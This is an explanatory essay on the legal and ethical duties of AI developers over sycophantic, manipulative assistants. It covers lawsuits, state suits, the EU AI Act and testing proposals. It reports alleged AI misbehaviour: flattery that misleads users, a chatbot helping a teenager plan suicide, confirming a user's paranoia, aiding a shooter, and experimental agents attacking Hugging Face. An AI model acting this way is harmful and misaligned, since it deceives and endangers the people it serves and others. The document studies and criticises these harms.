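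Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. She alleged that Google was a component supplier because it had helped integrate its models into the app, and that it had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Google replied that it was a separate company and hadn't designed or managed the app. Conway let both claims proceed. The developer of Dana's assistant is in a somewhat similar position, because it supplied the model inside another firm's product. A component supplier isn't normally liable for everything a customer builds with the component, but it can be liable if the component was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration.

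Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. The ruling shows that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Flattery is more central to the suit that Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) calls it the first wrongful-death suit against the company and describes how the case turned a technical term into a legal accusation.

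The parents allege that GPT-4o was defective because OpenAI designed it to validate whatever users felt and to make them emotionally dependent, and that the company cut its safety testing short. According to their complaint, ChatGPT told Adam it wouldn't try to talk him out of his feelings, and helped him plan his death. They later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards to keep people engaged. This moves their accusation from the known version of the restaurant case towards the planned one.

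OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer of November 2025, it blamed his misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, which bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, forbid users to bypass its safeguards, and tell them not to treat its responses as their only source of truth.

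Misuse is normally a complete defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and distressed teenagers can be expected to talk to chatbots. A disclaimer usually does not protect a manufacturer from strict liability for a physical injury. The terms might hurt Dana more than the Raines, because her loss is financial and courts are more willing to enforce a limit on liability between a business customer and its supplier.

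The Raines' case was still heading for a jury when Digitalic wrote about it in July 2026, and there appears to have been no verdict since. Many similar suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California has brought many of them together in one coordinated proceeding. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One client, Garrett Works, had wanted an authoritative source of information and allegedly became psychotic after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Coordination lets one judge manage the cases together, but doesn't establish that any of the claims are true.

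### When a user harms someone else

In April 2025, a student at Florida State University shot and killed two people and wounded six. The widow of one of the victims sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 (*Joshi v. OpenAI*). The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed in the state's own suit draws on her suit. It alleges that ChatGPT discussed with the gunman what makes a shooting national news, told him when the student union was busiest, and explained his gun to him minutes before he used it.

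OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University (FSU) shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that the gunman's plans were unknowable to it and that the law did not oblige it to alert anybody. No ruling on the request has been reported.

People generally have no legal duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, but some relationships create one. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, for example, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The plaintiffs therefore have to show either that OpenAI had a comparable duty or that it created the danger itself through a defective product.

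The Florida shooting is only loosely connected with flattery, since a blunt assistant could have given the same information. A closer case is the suit that the estate of Suzanne Adams brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid belief that she was spying on him. If this is true, the assistant's agreement with a user harmed someone outside the conversation, as it did with Dana's brother, although a killing is far harder to foresee than a loan. This case also has no reported verdict.

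### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue over misleading claims and unfair practices under consumer protection laws, which cover financial harm. They don't need to prove that flattery injured a particular person.

Florida sued first, in June 2026. In its complaint, the state calls sycophancy a "design feature" and says that designing ChatGPT to act like a friend to teenagers was reckless at best and wilful at worst. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists ten counts, including gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer law. Quartz (2026) reports that Florida also alleges that constant affirmation makes users emotionally dependent and eventually pushes them to pay for premium subscriptions.

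"Design feature" could mean that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, or only that its design made it do so. PPC Land notes that Florida relies on OpenAI's April 2025 admission about GPT-4o. But OpenAI described that episode as a mistake in training and testing, so the admission is better evidence that the design caused flattery than that OpenAI intended it. Proof that the design caused flattery may be enough for a claim of design defect, but a claim of wilful conduct needs more.

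Some of Florida's evidence is close to Dana's situation. The complaint describes an advertising campaign that showed ChatGPT helping a growing family tamale business with pricing, staffing and repairs. It alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, and that ChatGPT gave users incorrect tax advice while assuring them, "You do NOT need a CPA." A company that advertises an assistant as a capable business adviser is in a weak position to argue later that a customer should never have relied on it.

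On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

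The states differ in emphasis. Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, alleging that OpenAI built it to simulate compassion and prolong conversations (Open Magazine, *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). Iowa's petition accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, especially for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

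OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young people. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that "no system can be perfect" but that it will keep adding safeguards. These protections answer the claims about children better than the claim that OpenAI used agreeableness to build trust. Texas filed a similar suit later in October, accusing the company of releasing a chatbot that is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. New York has not sued but has demanded documents, and Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that the subpoena covers user engagement and sycophancy. The documents could matter more than the accusations, because only internal records can show whether a company planned the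 flattery, knew about it or never checked for it.

In its November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges unfair competition and public nuisance after experimental OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The state argues that calling the AI "rogue" is irrelevant, because the attack was foreseeable once OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models without proper oversight. The same argument would apply to flattery too, since a developer that releases a model it knows to be sycophantic can't blame the model for what it says.

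None of these state suits had reached a judgment by early December.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies when all of the following are true:

- The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
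- It causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

Losing one's savings could be significant harm, since the Act's preamble includes serious effects on financial interests. Harm to "another person" would cover the brother. The preamble also includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the ban does not depend on the hidden-influence account of manipulation. Dana would again have difficulty showing that she would have decided differently without the praise.

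The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, while "effect" seems not to. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission favours the broader reading, in which the ban can cover a system even if neither its provider nor its deployer meant it to manipulate anyone. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these succeed in training on human feedback, much as the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. A provider's efforts to prevent and reduce such behaviour still count in its favour, and the preamble allows for outside factors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

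So the ban could cover the known version of Dana's case, and possibly the unchecked one, though probably not the checked one. This is close to treating recklessness as enough for manipulation. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "purposefully" more strictly.

The Act also classifies the parties differently. Its ban applies to AI systems, and the "provider" of a system is whoever puts it on the market under their own name. The firm that sells the small-business app would therefore probably be a provider, not just a deployer, and the ban would apply to it most directly. A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the public purse, and the Act does not itself entitle Dana to compensation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to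 delay the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the wording on manipulative techniques.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation. EU countries must apply it to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products, but an assistant released earlier can come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially.

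The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a long dispute. The injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. That would help someone like Dana, who can't see how a developer trained its model.

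When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them. The deployer could be liable for the app and the developer for the model inside it, and they would then divide the compensation between themselves. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but can't reduce it merely because a third party's conduct also contributed. A company can't use its terms of use to exclude its liability to the injured person.

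The directive also covers the case where the deployer retrains an open model until it praises almost every plan. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

Dana would still get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used solely for work. A European family in the Raines' position could use it, but a restaurant owner who had lost her savings would need a claim under national contract, consumer or negligence law.

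### Companion-chatbot laws

A few US states have passed laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a user could be misled, and to remind minors to take breaks. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, so the law does little to address manipulation directly.

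Washington State went further with HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. Its examples include excessive praise intended to create emotional attachment or prolong use, and simulated distress when the user wants to leave. These cover the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps and one kind of flattery. The law would not help Dana, who is an adult using a business app.

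### A legal right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation As Theft*, Cass Sunstein compares some manipulators to thieves, because they take people's money or time without their genuine agreement. The law forbids theft by force and by lies, so he thinks it should go beyond fraud and false advertising and also forbid theft by manipulation.

He would begin by prohibiting particular practices and making clear that they are wrong because they are manipulative, even if they don't amount to fraud. He does not propose banning everything that might count as manipulation. The law doesn't punish every lie or act of unkindness, and a general right not to be manipulated could be so vague that companies wouldn't know what it forbade, or so broad that it covered ordinary advertising.

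Legislators could act before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation. Anyone who sees a chatbot plead with a child not to log off can recognise the problem, whether the plea works by trickery or by pressure. Courts already apply standards such as "reasonable care" without an exact definition and make them more precise one case at a time. Florida takes another approach in its complaint, arguing that the harm to consumers is substantial, outweighs the benefits and cannot reasonably be avoided, which a judge can assess without deciding what manipulation is.

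If a statute lists banned practices, a model trained only against those might learn new manipulative ones, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered the training data in their booking simulation. A general standard such as the EU's can catch tactics that nobody has listed yet, but it leaves companies less certain about what they may do. A law could combine the two, banning specific practices such as pleading and applying a broader test based on serious harm to the rest. Flattery like that in Dana's conversation would mostly fall under the broader test, because no sensible list would ban praise, which becomes harmful only when it replaces something the user needed to know.

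## What developers and deployers owe users in design

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, but developers decide what to reward, test and release before someone like Dana opens an app. Some of their duties in making those decisions follow from the duty of ordinary care. Others arise only if approval training manipulates people, or if a developer owes its users something like a trustee's loyalty.

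### Which duties depend on manipulation

A company that gives advice to many people should find out how that advice tends to go wrong, reduce the serious risks and tell people about those that remain. Developers know that approval training encourages flattery, and false praise for a business plan can cost someone her savings, so they should test for flattery. The same duties would apply to an overly negative assistant that talked people out of sound businesses, although few people would call that manipulation.

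Whether approval training is manipulation matters more once flattery has become rare. If the developer in the checked version has reduced flattery so far that the burden of reducing it further would outweigh the remaining harm, ordinary care requires nothing more. But if approval still explains most of the remaining flattery, that flattery is manipulation on Klenk's account, which may give the developer another reason to change what it rewards.

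| Duty | Does ordinary care require it? | Does a theory of manipulation add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for flattery before release | Yes | No |
| Reduce known flattery or warn deployers about it | Yes | Little |
| Disclose a hidden sales goal | Usually, because biased advice can cost users money | Yes, because hiding the goal can be manipulative even if nobody loses money |
| Stop rewarding approval once flattery is rare | Only if the remaining harm justifies the cost | Yes, on Klenk's account |
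| Stop rewarding accurate praise just because people like it | No | Yes, on Klenk's account |

A company therefore can't put off testing until philosophers agree on what manipulation is.

### Designing an assistant to show reasons

Klenk wants engineers to treat the absence of manipulation as a design goal, like safety. A team would choose a definition of manipulation, ask users and other affected people what they think of it, and turn the result into product requirements. It would repeat these steps as it learned more.

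How the team defines manipulation affects what it builds. A disclaimer might be enough if manipulation is hidden influence. But Klenk thinks influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain it, and on that definition the team has to change how the assistant chooses its answers. One of his examples is a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." An assistant that aimed to show reasons might instead explain how much salt the meal contained and why that matters for the user's blood pressure.

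Klenk leaves concrete requirements to later work, apart from suggesting a comparison between the actual answer and one that aimed to reveal reasons. For an assistant like Dana's, it would be reasonable to require all of the following:

- The answer mentions the same serious flaws whether the plan belongs to the user or to a stranger.
- People who have studied the plan independently agree that the answer includes what matters most. This would catch a model that flatters strangers too.
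- Removing the approval reward from training doesn't change which flaws the answer mentions.

The last requirement is the closest to Klenk's definition. It is also the most expensive, because the developer has to train a second model, though a small one might be enough. The model in the earlier worked example would fail this requirement, because most of its flattery depended on the approval reward.

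A cheaper method would be to train the assistant to avoid answers that people have labeled manipulative. Klenk doubts that this would work well, because people often fail to notice manipulation and their judgments can differ sharply from philosophical definitions. He also wants developers to keep monitoring a system after release, since Microsoft's chatbot Tay worked well at first and then changed in response to what users sent it.

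### The argument for a fiduciary duty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers are fiduciaries to people who use an assistant over a long period. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, users can't inspect its training, and they come to rely on it as they share more about themselves.

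According to Lange, a developer owes users a fiduciary duty because it has undertaken to act for them. It undertakes this through the assistant's design, because an assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, regardless of the terms of use. Control alone isn't enough to create the duty, since employers control much of their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries.

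The resulting duty of loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interest in engagement above the user's interests. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her judgment was not independent. Similarly, a developer with a conflict of interest can wrong users it hasn't harmed. Under this duty, Dana wouldn't have to show that candid advice would have stopped her, which is the hardest thing for her to prove in court.

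Lange objects only to some uses of ratings. A signal that tracks what benefits users creates no conflict. Satisfaction is an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the guide is misleading and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Targets for retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. The planned version is therefore disloyal, and so is the known version if the developer was protecting engagement. The unchecked version is a failure of care.

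A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, or else keep it from affecting decisions. If neither is possible, the fiduciary must stop the conflicted activity. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training, and having outsiders review their choices. The conflict is harder to isolate for a developer than for a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from the advice, because engagement may be part of what the model learns to produce. Dana's developer could stop the conflicted activity without closing the app by removing engagement from the training signal.

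### Harm that only the developer can see

Dana sees one verdict on one plan, but the developer could look across thousands of conversations and notice that the assistant calls almost every plan strong. Lange thinks this creates a duty to know. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look for it is at fault, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. The duty matters especially when people change gradually, because someone who reads one exchange at a time can easily miss a change that takes months.

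But to detect such patterns, a developer has to watch its users more closely, and Lange acknowledges that this gives the developer more power over them. People tell assistants about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and a company could use records of these conversations to sell them things. On the other hand, a company could make harm impossible to detect and use privacy as an excuse. Lange would accept such a design if privacy was the real reason, but not if the company wanted to avoid finding out about harm. He wants companies to document their reasons so that outsiders can check them, but leaves open how to weigh privacy against detection.

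Some monitoring can be fairly unintrusive. For example, a company can measure how often its assistant praises flawed plans without knowing who wrote them. Identifying a particular user who is becoming delusional requires much closer observation and needs a stronger justification.

### Are developers like doctors and lawyers?

The comparison with doctors and lawyers supports the rule against conflicts of interest. A patient can't easily tell whether a surgeon recommends an operation for her health or for the fee, and Dana can't tell whether the assistant praised her plan because it was good. Developers have more control over the relationship than doctors do because, as Lange points out, a developer designs the assistant and can change it at any time, while a doctor can't rewrite the terms alone.

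The comparison with lawyers works less well for duties to individuals. A lawyer listens to a particular client and normally refuses to represent both sides of a dispute. A developer sets one policy for millions of strangers, and the same model may advise both Dana and the landlord she is negotiating with. A gentle answer might help one user start a sound business and lead another to ignore the rent. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Lawyers also have a strict duty of confidentiality. If developers take on a lawyer's duty to know about people's affairs, they should accept strict limits on how they use that information.

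The weakest step in the argument is the claim that developers undertake to act on users' behalf. A shop assistant can be attentive without promising to put the customer's interests first. A developer who sells an app as a business adviser comes closer to making that promise than one who offers a general chatbot with a friendly manner. The duty also depends on extended use, so Dana would have a better claim if she had planned her restaurant with the app for three months than if she had pasted in her plan once.

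If the analogy fails, developers still have ordinary duties to test their models and avoid misleading people, but they don't have the special duty that makes conflicted training wrong even when no user is worse off.

### Transparency and second opinions

Tarsney proposes two safeguards that don't depend on the assistant being candid. The first is "extreme transparency", under which anything an AI system writes would carry a record, perhaps behind a QR code, of the model version, the prompt and the unedited output.

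In Dana's case, the record would reveal the deployer's instruction to "be encouraging". If she had sent her brother an excerpt, he could have used the record to open the full answer and see that it never mentioned the rent. Naming the model would help only if someone had tested it for flattery and published the results. These rules would be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download.

Tarsney's other safeguard is a defensive system, a separate AI that checks what an assistant writes and adds missing context. It might add a note beside the praise for Dana's plan: "This forecast assumes that every table fills twice a night from the first week." Developers could train such a system by rewarding notes that bring people closer to the conclusions they reach after long investigation. Alternatively, evaluators could investigate a claim before scoring the notes about it, so that, unlike Dana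 with her thumbs-up button, they would know what the answer had left out.

Tarsney suggests that governments could require these notes, companies could agree to provide them, or non-profits could offer them through a browser extension. A developer that can build a system to write the notes could also use it to improve its own assistant's answers, so a separate system is most valuable when it comes from someone with no stake in keeping the user happy. That system could also learn to flatter people if its developer trained it on quick ratings.

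### What to reward and test before release

Developers can keep asking people to rate answers, but they should ask people who are in a position to judge them. Raters could look for flaws in a plan before comparing two answers, or users could rate advice months later, once they know how it turned out.

In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials list questions for AI companies. The questions include how a company separates accuracy from user satisfaction in training, and whether it has compared flattering and non-flattering versions to see which brings in more users or paid subscriptions.

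Before release, the developer can give the model plans with known flaws and count how often it fails to mention the flaws. A model that does this 22% of the time would almost certainly do it at least once in 20 plans. But a model that does it 1% of the time would pass a 20-plan test about 82% of the time, and the developer would need about 300 plans for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. For an app that assesses a million flawed plans a year, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 misleading answers.

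A low average rate of flattery can also hide a serious problem. If a model flatters 2% of users 90% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, its overall rate is only 2.8%. Tests should therefore cover different kinds of user, long conversations and typical deployer instructions such as "be encouraging". Georgetown Law also asks whether longer memory makes a model more likely to produce extreme or uncritical answers.

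The developer should decide in advance what results would stop a release. It would be sensible to hold back any version that is clearly worse than the current one at warning people about serious risks, however much trial users like it. If expert testers feel uneasy, the developer should investigate before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception or personality, for example, even if its user tests looked good. Someone whose bonus depends on a launch is poorly placed to decide whether to delay it. Georgetown Law asks who authorises an update and whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when user numbers grow.

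### What to monitor, disclose and let users control

Some problems appear only after release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Flattery needs its own monitoring, since praise for a restaurant plan wouldn't normally trigger a content filter.

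Developers should tell deployers how often the model flatters people and under what instructions. Users need to know about serious risks at the point where they affect a decision, so the best disclosure for Dana would have been a sentence about the rent in the answer itself. Georgetown Law asks whether companies have informed users who received dangerous sycophantic answers. If the deployer discovered the problem a week after Dana's conversation, it could contact everyone who had asked the model to assess a plan, and the message might reach her before she signed the lease.

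Users should be able to choose the assistant's tone without giving up its honesty. OpenAI, for example, lets people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emoji. Training or telling a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so developers should test how accurate its advice is at each setting.

The deployer may also choose a tone or limit the assistant to business topics, but it shouldn't tell the assistant to hide serious problems from people who ask about them, or to promote a loan while appearing neutral. The developer can forbid such instructions in its terms and train the model to ignore them. If the deployer runs its own copy of an open model, the developer can't enforce these limits, and the duty falls mainly on the deployer. Lange likewise assigns each fiduciary duty to whoever controls the relevant decision.

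### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 edition) and Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) agree on much of this. The table compares their instructions to models.

| Topic | OpenAI | Askell and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests | Be diplomatic without being dishonest |
| Engagement | Support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance | Avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest |
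| Manipulation | Never serve targeted or large-scale manipulation | Don't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning |
| Deployers' instructions | Follow them unless they conflict with OpenAI's higher-level rules | Follow them within limits, but don't manipulate users against their interests |

Anthropic's rule on manipulation applies more directly than OpenAI's to a single conversation like Dana's. OpenAI's rule is mainly a promise about how people may use its models, so the company's rules on honesty and sycophancy are more relevant to her case. According to its release notes, OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as Dana's assumption about full tables.

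Both documents mostly govern what the model does, while Lange's duty of loyalty is about how the company makes decisions. A developer could tell its model not to flatter anyone and still let the staff responsible for subscriptions choose the training rewards.

Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. As *SpecEval* (2025) points out, OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since introduced tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Anthropic promises to report gaps between its constitution and Claude's behaviour.

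### Have the companies reduced flattery?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them, and acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. After complaints about the new model's manner, OpenAI made it warmer and said that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, a developer can make a model somewhat warmer without making it more sycophantic.

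In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used automated tools to find about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% against 9%).

Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships in which users put this kind of pressure on the model. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics.

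Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because it changed many other things between models. Another Claude model judged which answers were sycophantic and may have missed some of the same problems. Anthropic also didn't report whether users found the new answers colder or less useful.

Other evidence suggests that such costs exist but can be managed. People liked the objective assistant less in Naveed and Fain's experiment, and Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 5 was a "wet blanket" slightly more often than Sonnet 4.6. Developers should therefore measure undeserved criticism as well as undeserved praise, or they may replace one bias with another.

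### Paternalism and competition

One could object that a developer has no right to decide that users need criticism. Lange argues that it can indeed be wrong to change an assistant for users' own good without their agreement. In his example, a developer makes an assistant push back more often, overriding settings that some users had chosen. The developer gives notice and expects to lose business, but it still imposes its own view of how people should use the product.

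But telling people about a problem is different from resisting their decisions. If the assistant mentions the rent and Dana decides to open anyway, it can help her choose tables without raising the matter every day. OpenAI similarly recommends that the assistant briefly point out a conflict with the user's long-term goals and then respect the user's decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* describes the assistant as an adviser who may suggest alternatives the user hasn't considered. For example, it could suggest starting with a market stall, which Dana might prefer but would be free to decline.

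Competition is a harder problem. OpenAI expects the market to punish deployers that restrict their users too much, but the market could also reward deployers for flattering users. In Nautilus' *I asked Claude why it won't stop flattering me*, Claude answered that users who dislike being challenged can find another chatbot. A model's answer is not evidence about the industry, but Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a flattering assistant.

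This makes candour more expensive for a company, but it doesn't excuse giving advice the company knows is misleading. It is also a good reason for common rules and published tests. If every business app had to report how often it missed serious flaws, a candid one could advertise its results, and Dana could consider them before choosing.

### What is left for the user

Warnings can't be the main way to protect users from flattery. Lange points out that people who read a warning about flattery when they sign up tend to forget it, or assume that it doesn't apply to the answer in front of them. Users also can't change how the assistant was trained, so a company that relies on a warning leaves them with a problem that the company could have reduced.

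Users still have some responsibility when a decision is serious. Dana could ask the assistant for the strongest case against her plan, or present the plan as a stranger's. Tarsney cites a suggestion by Evans and colleagues that users ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. None of these approaches guarantees a candid answer, so she should also check the plan's most important assumption herself.

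How much more a user should do depends on what help she can get. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, and some said they used AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. It would be unfair to expect them to pay for a second opinion, but even a user who can't afford an accountant can tell her brother that the praise came from an app.
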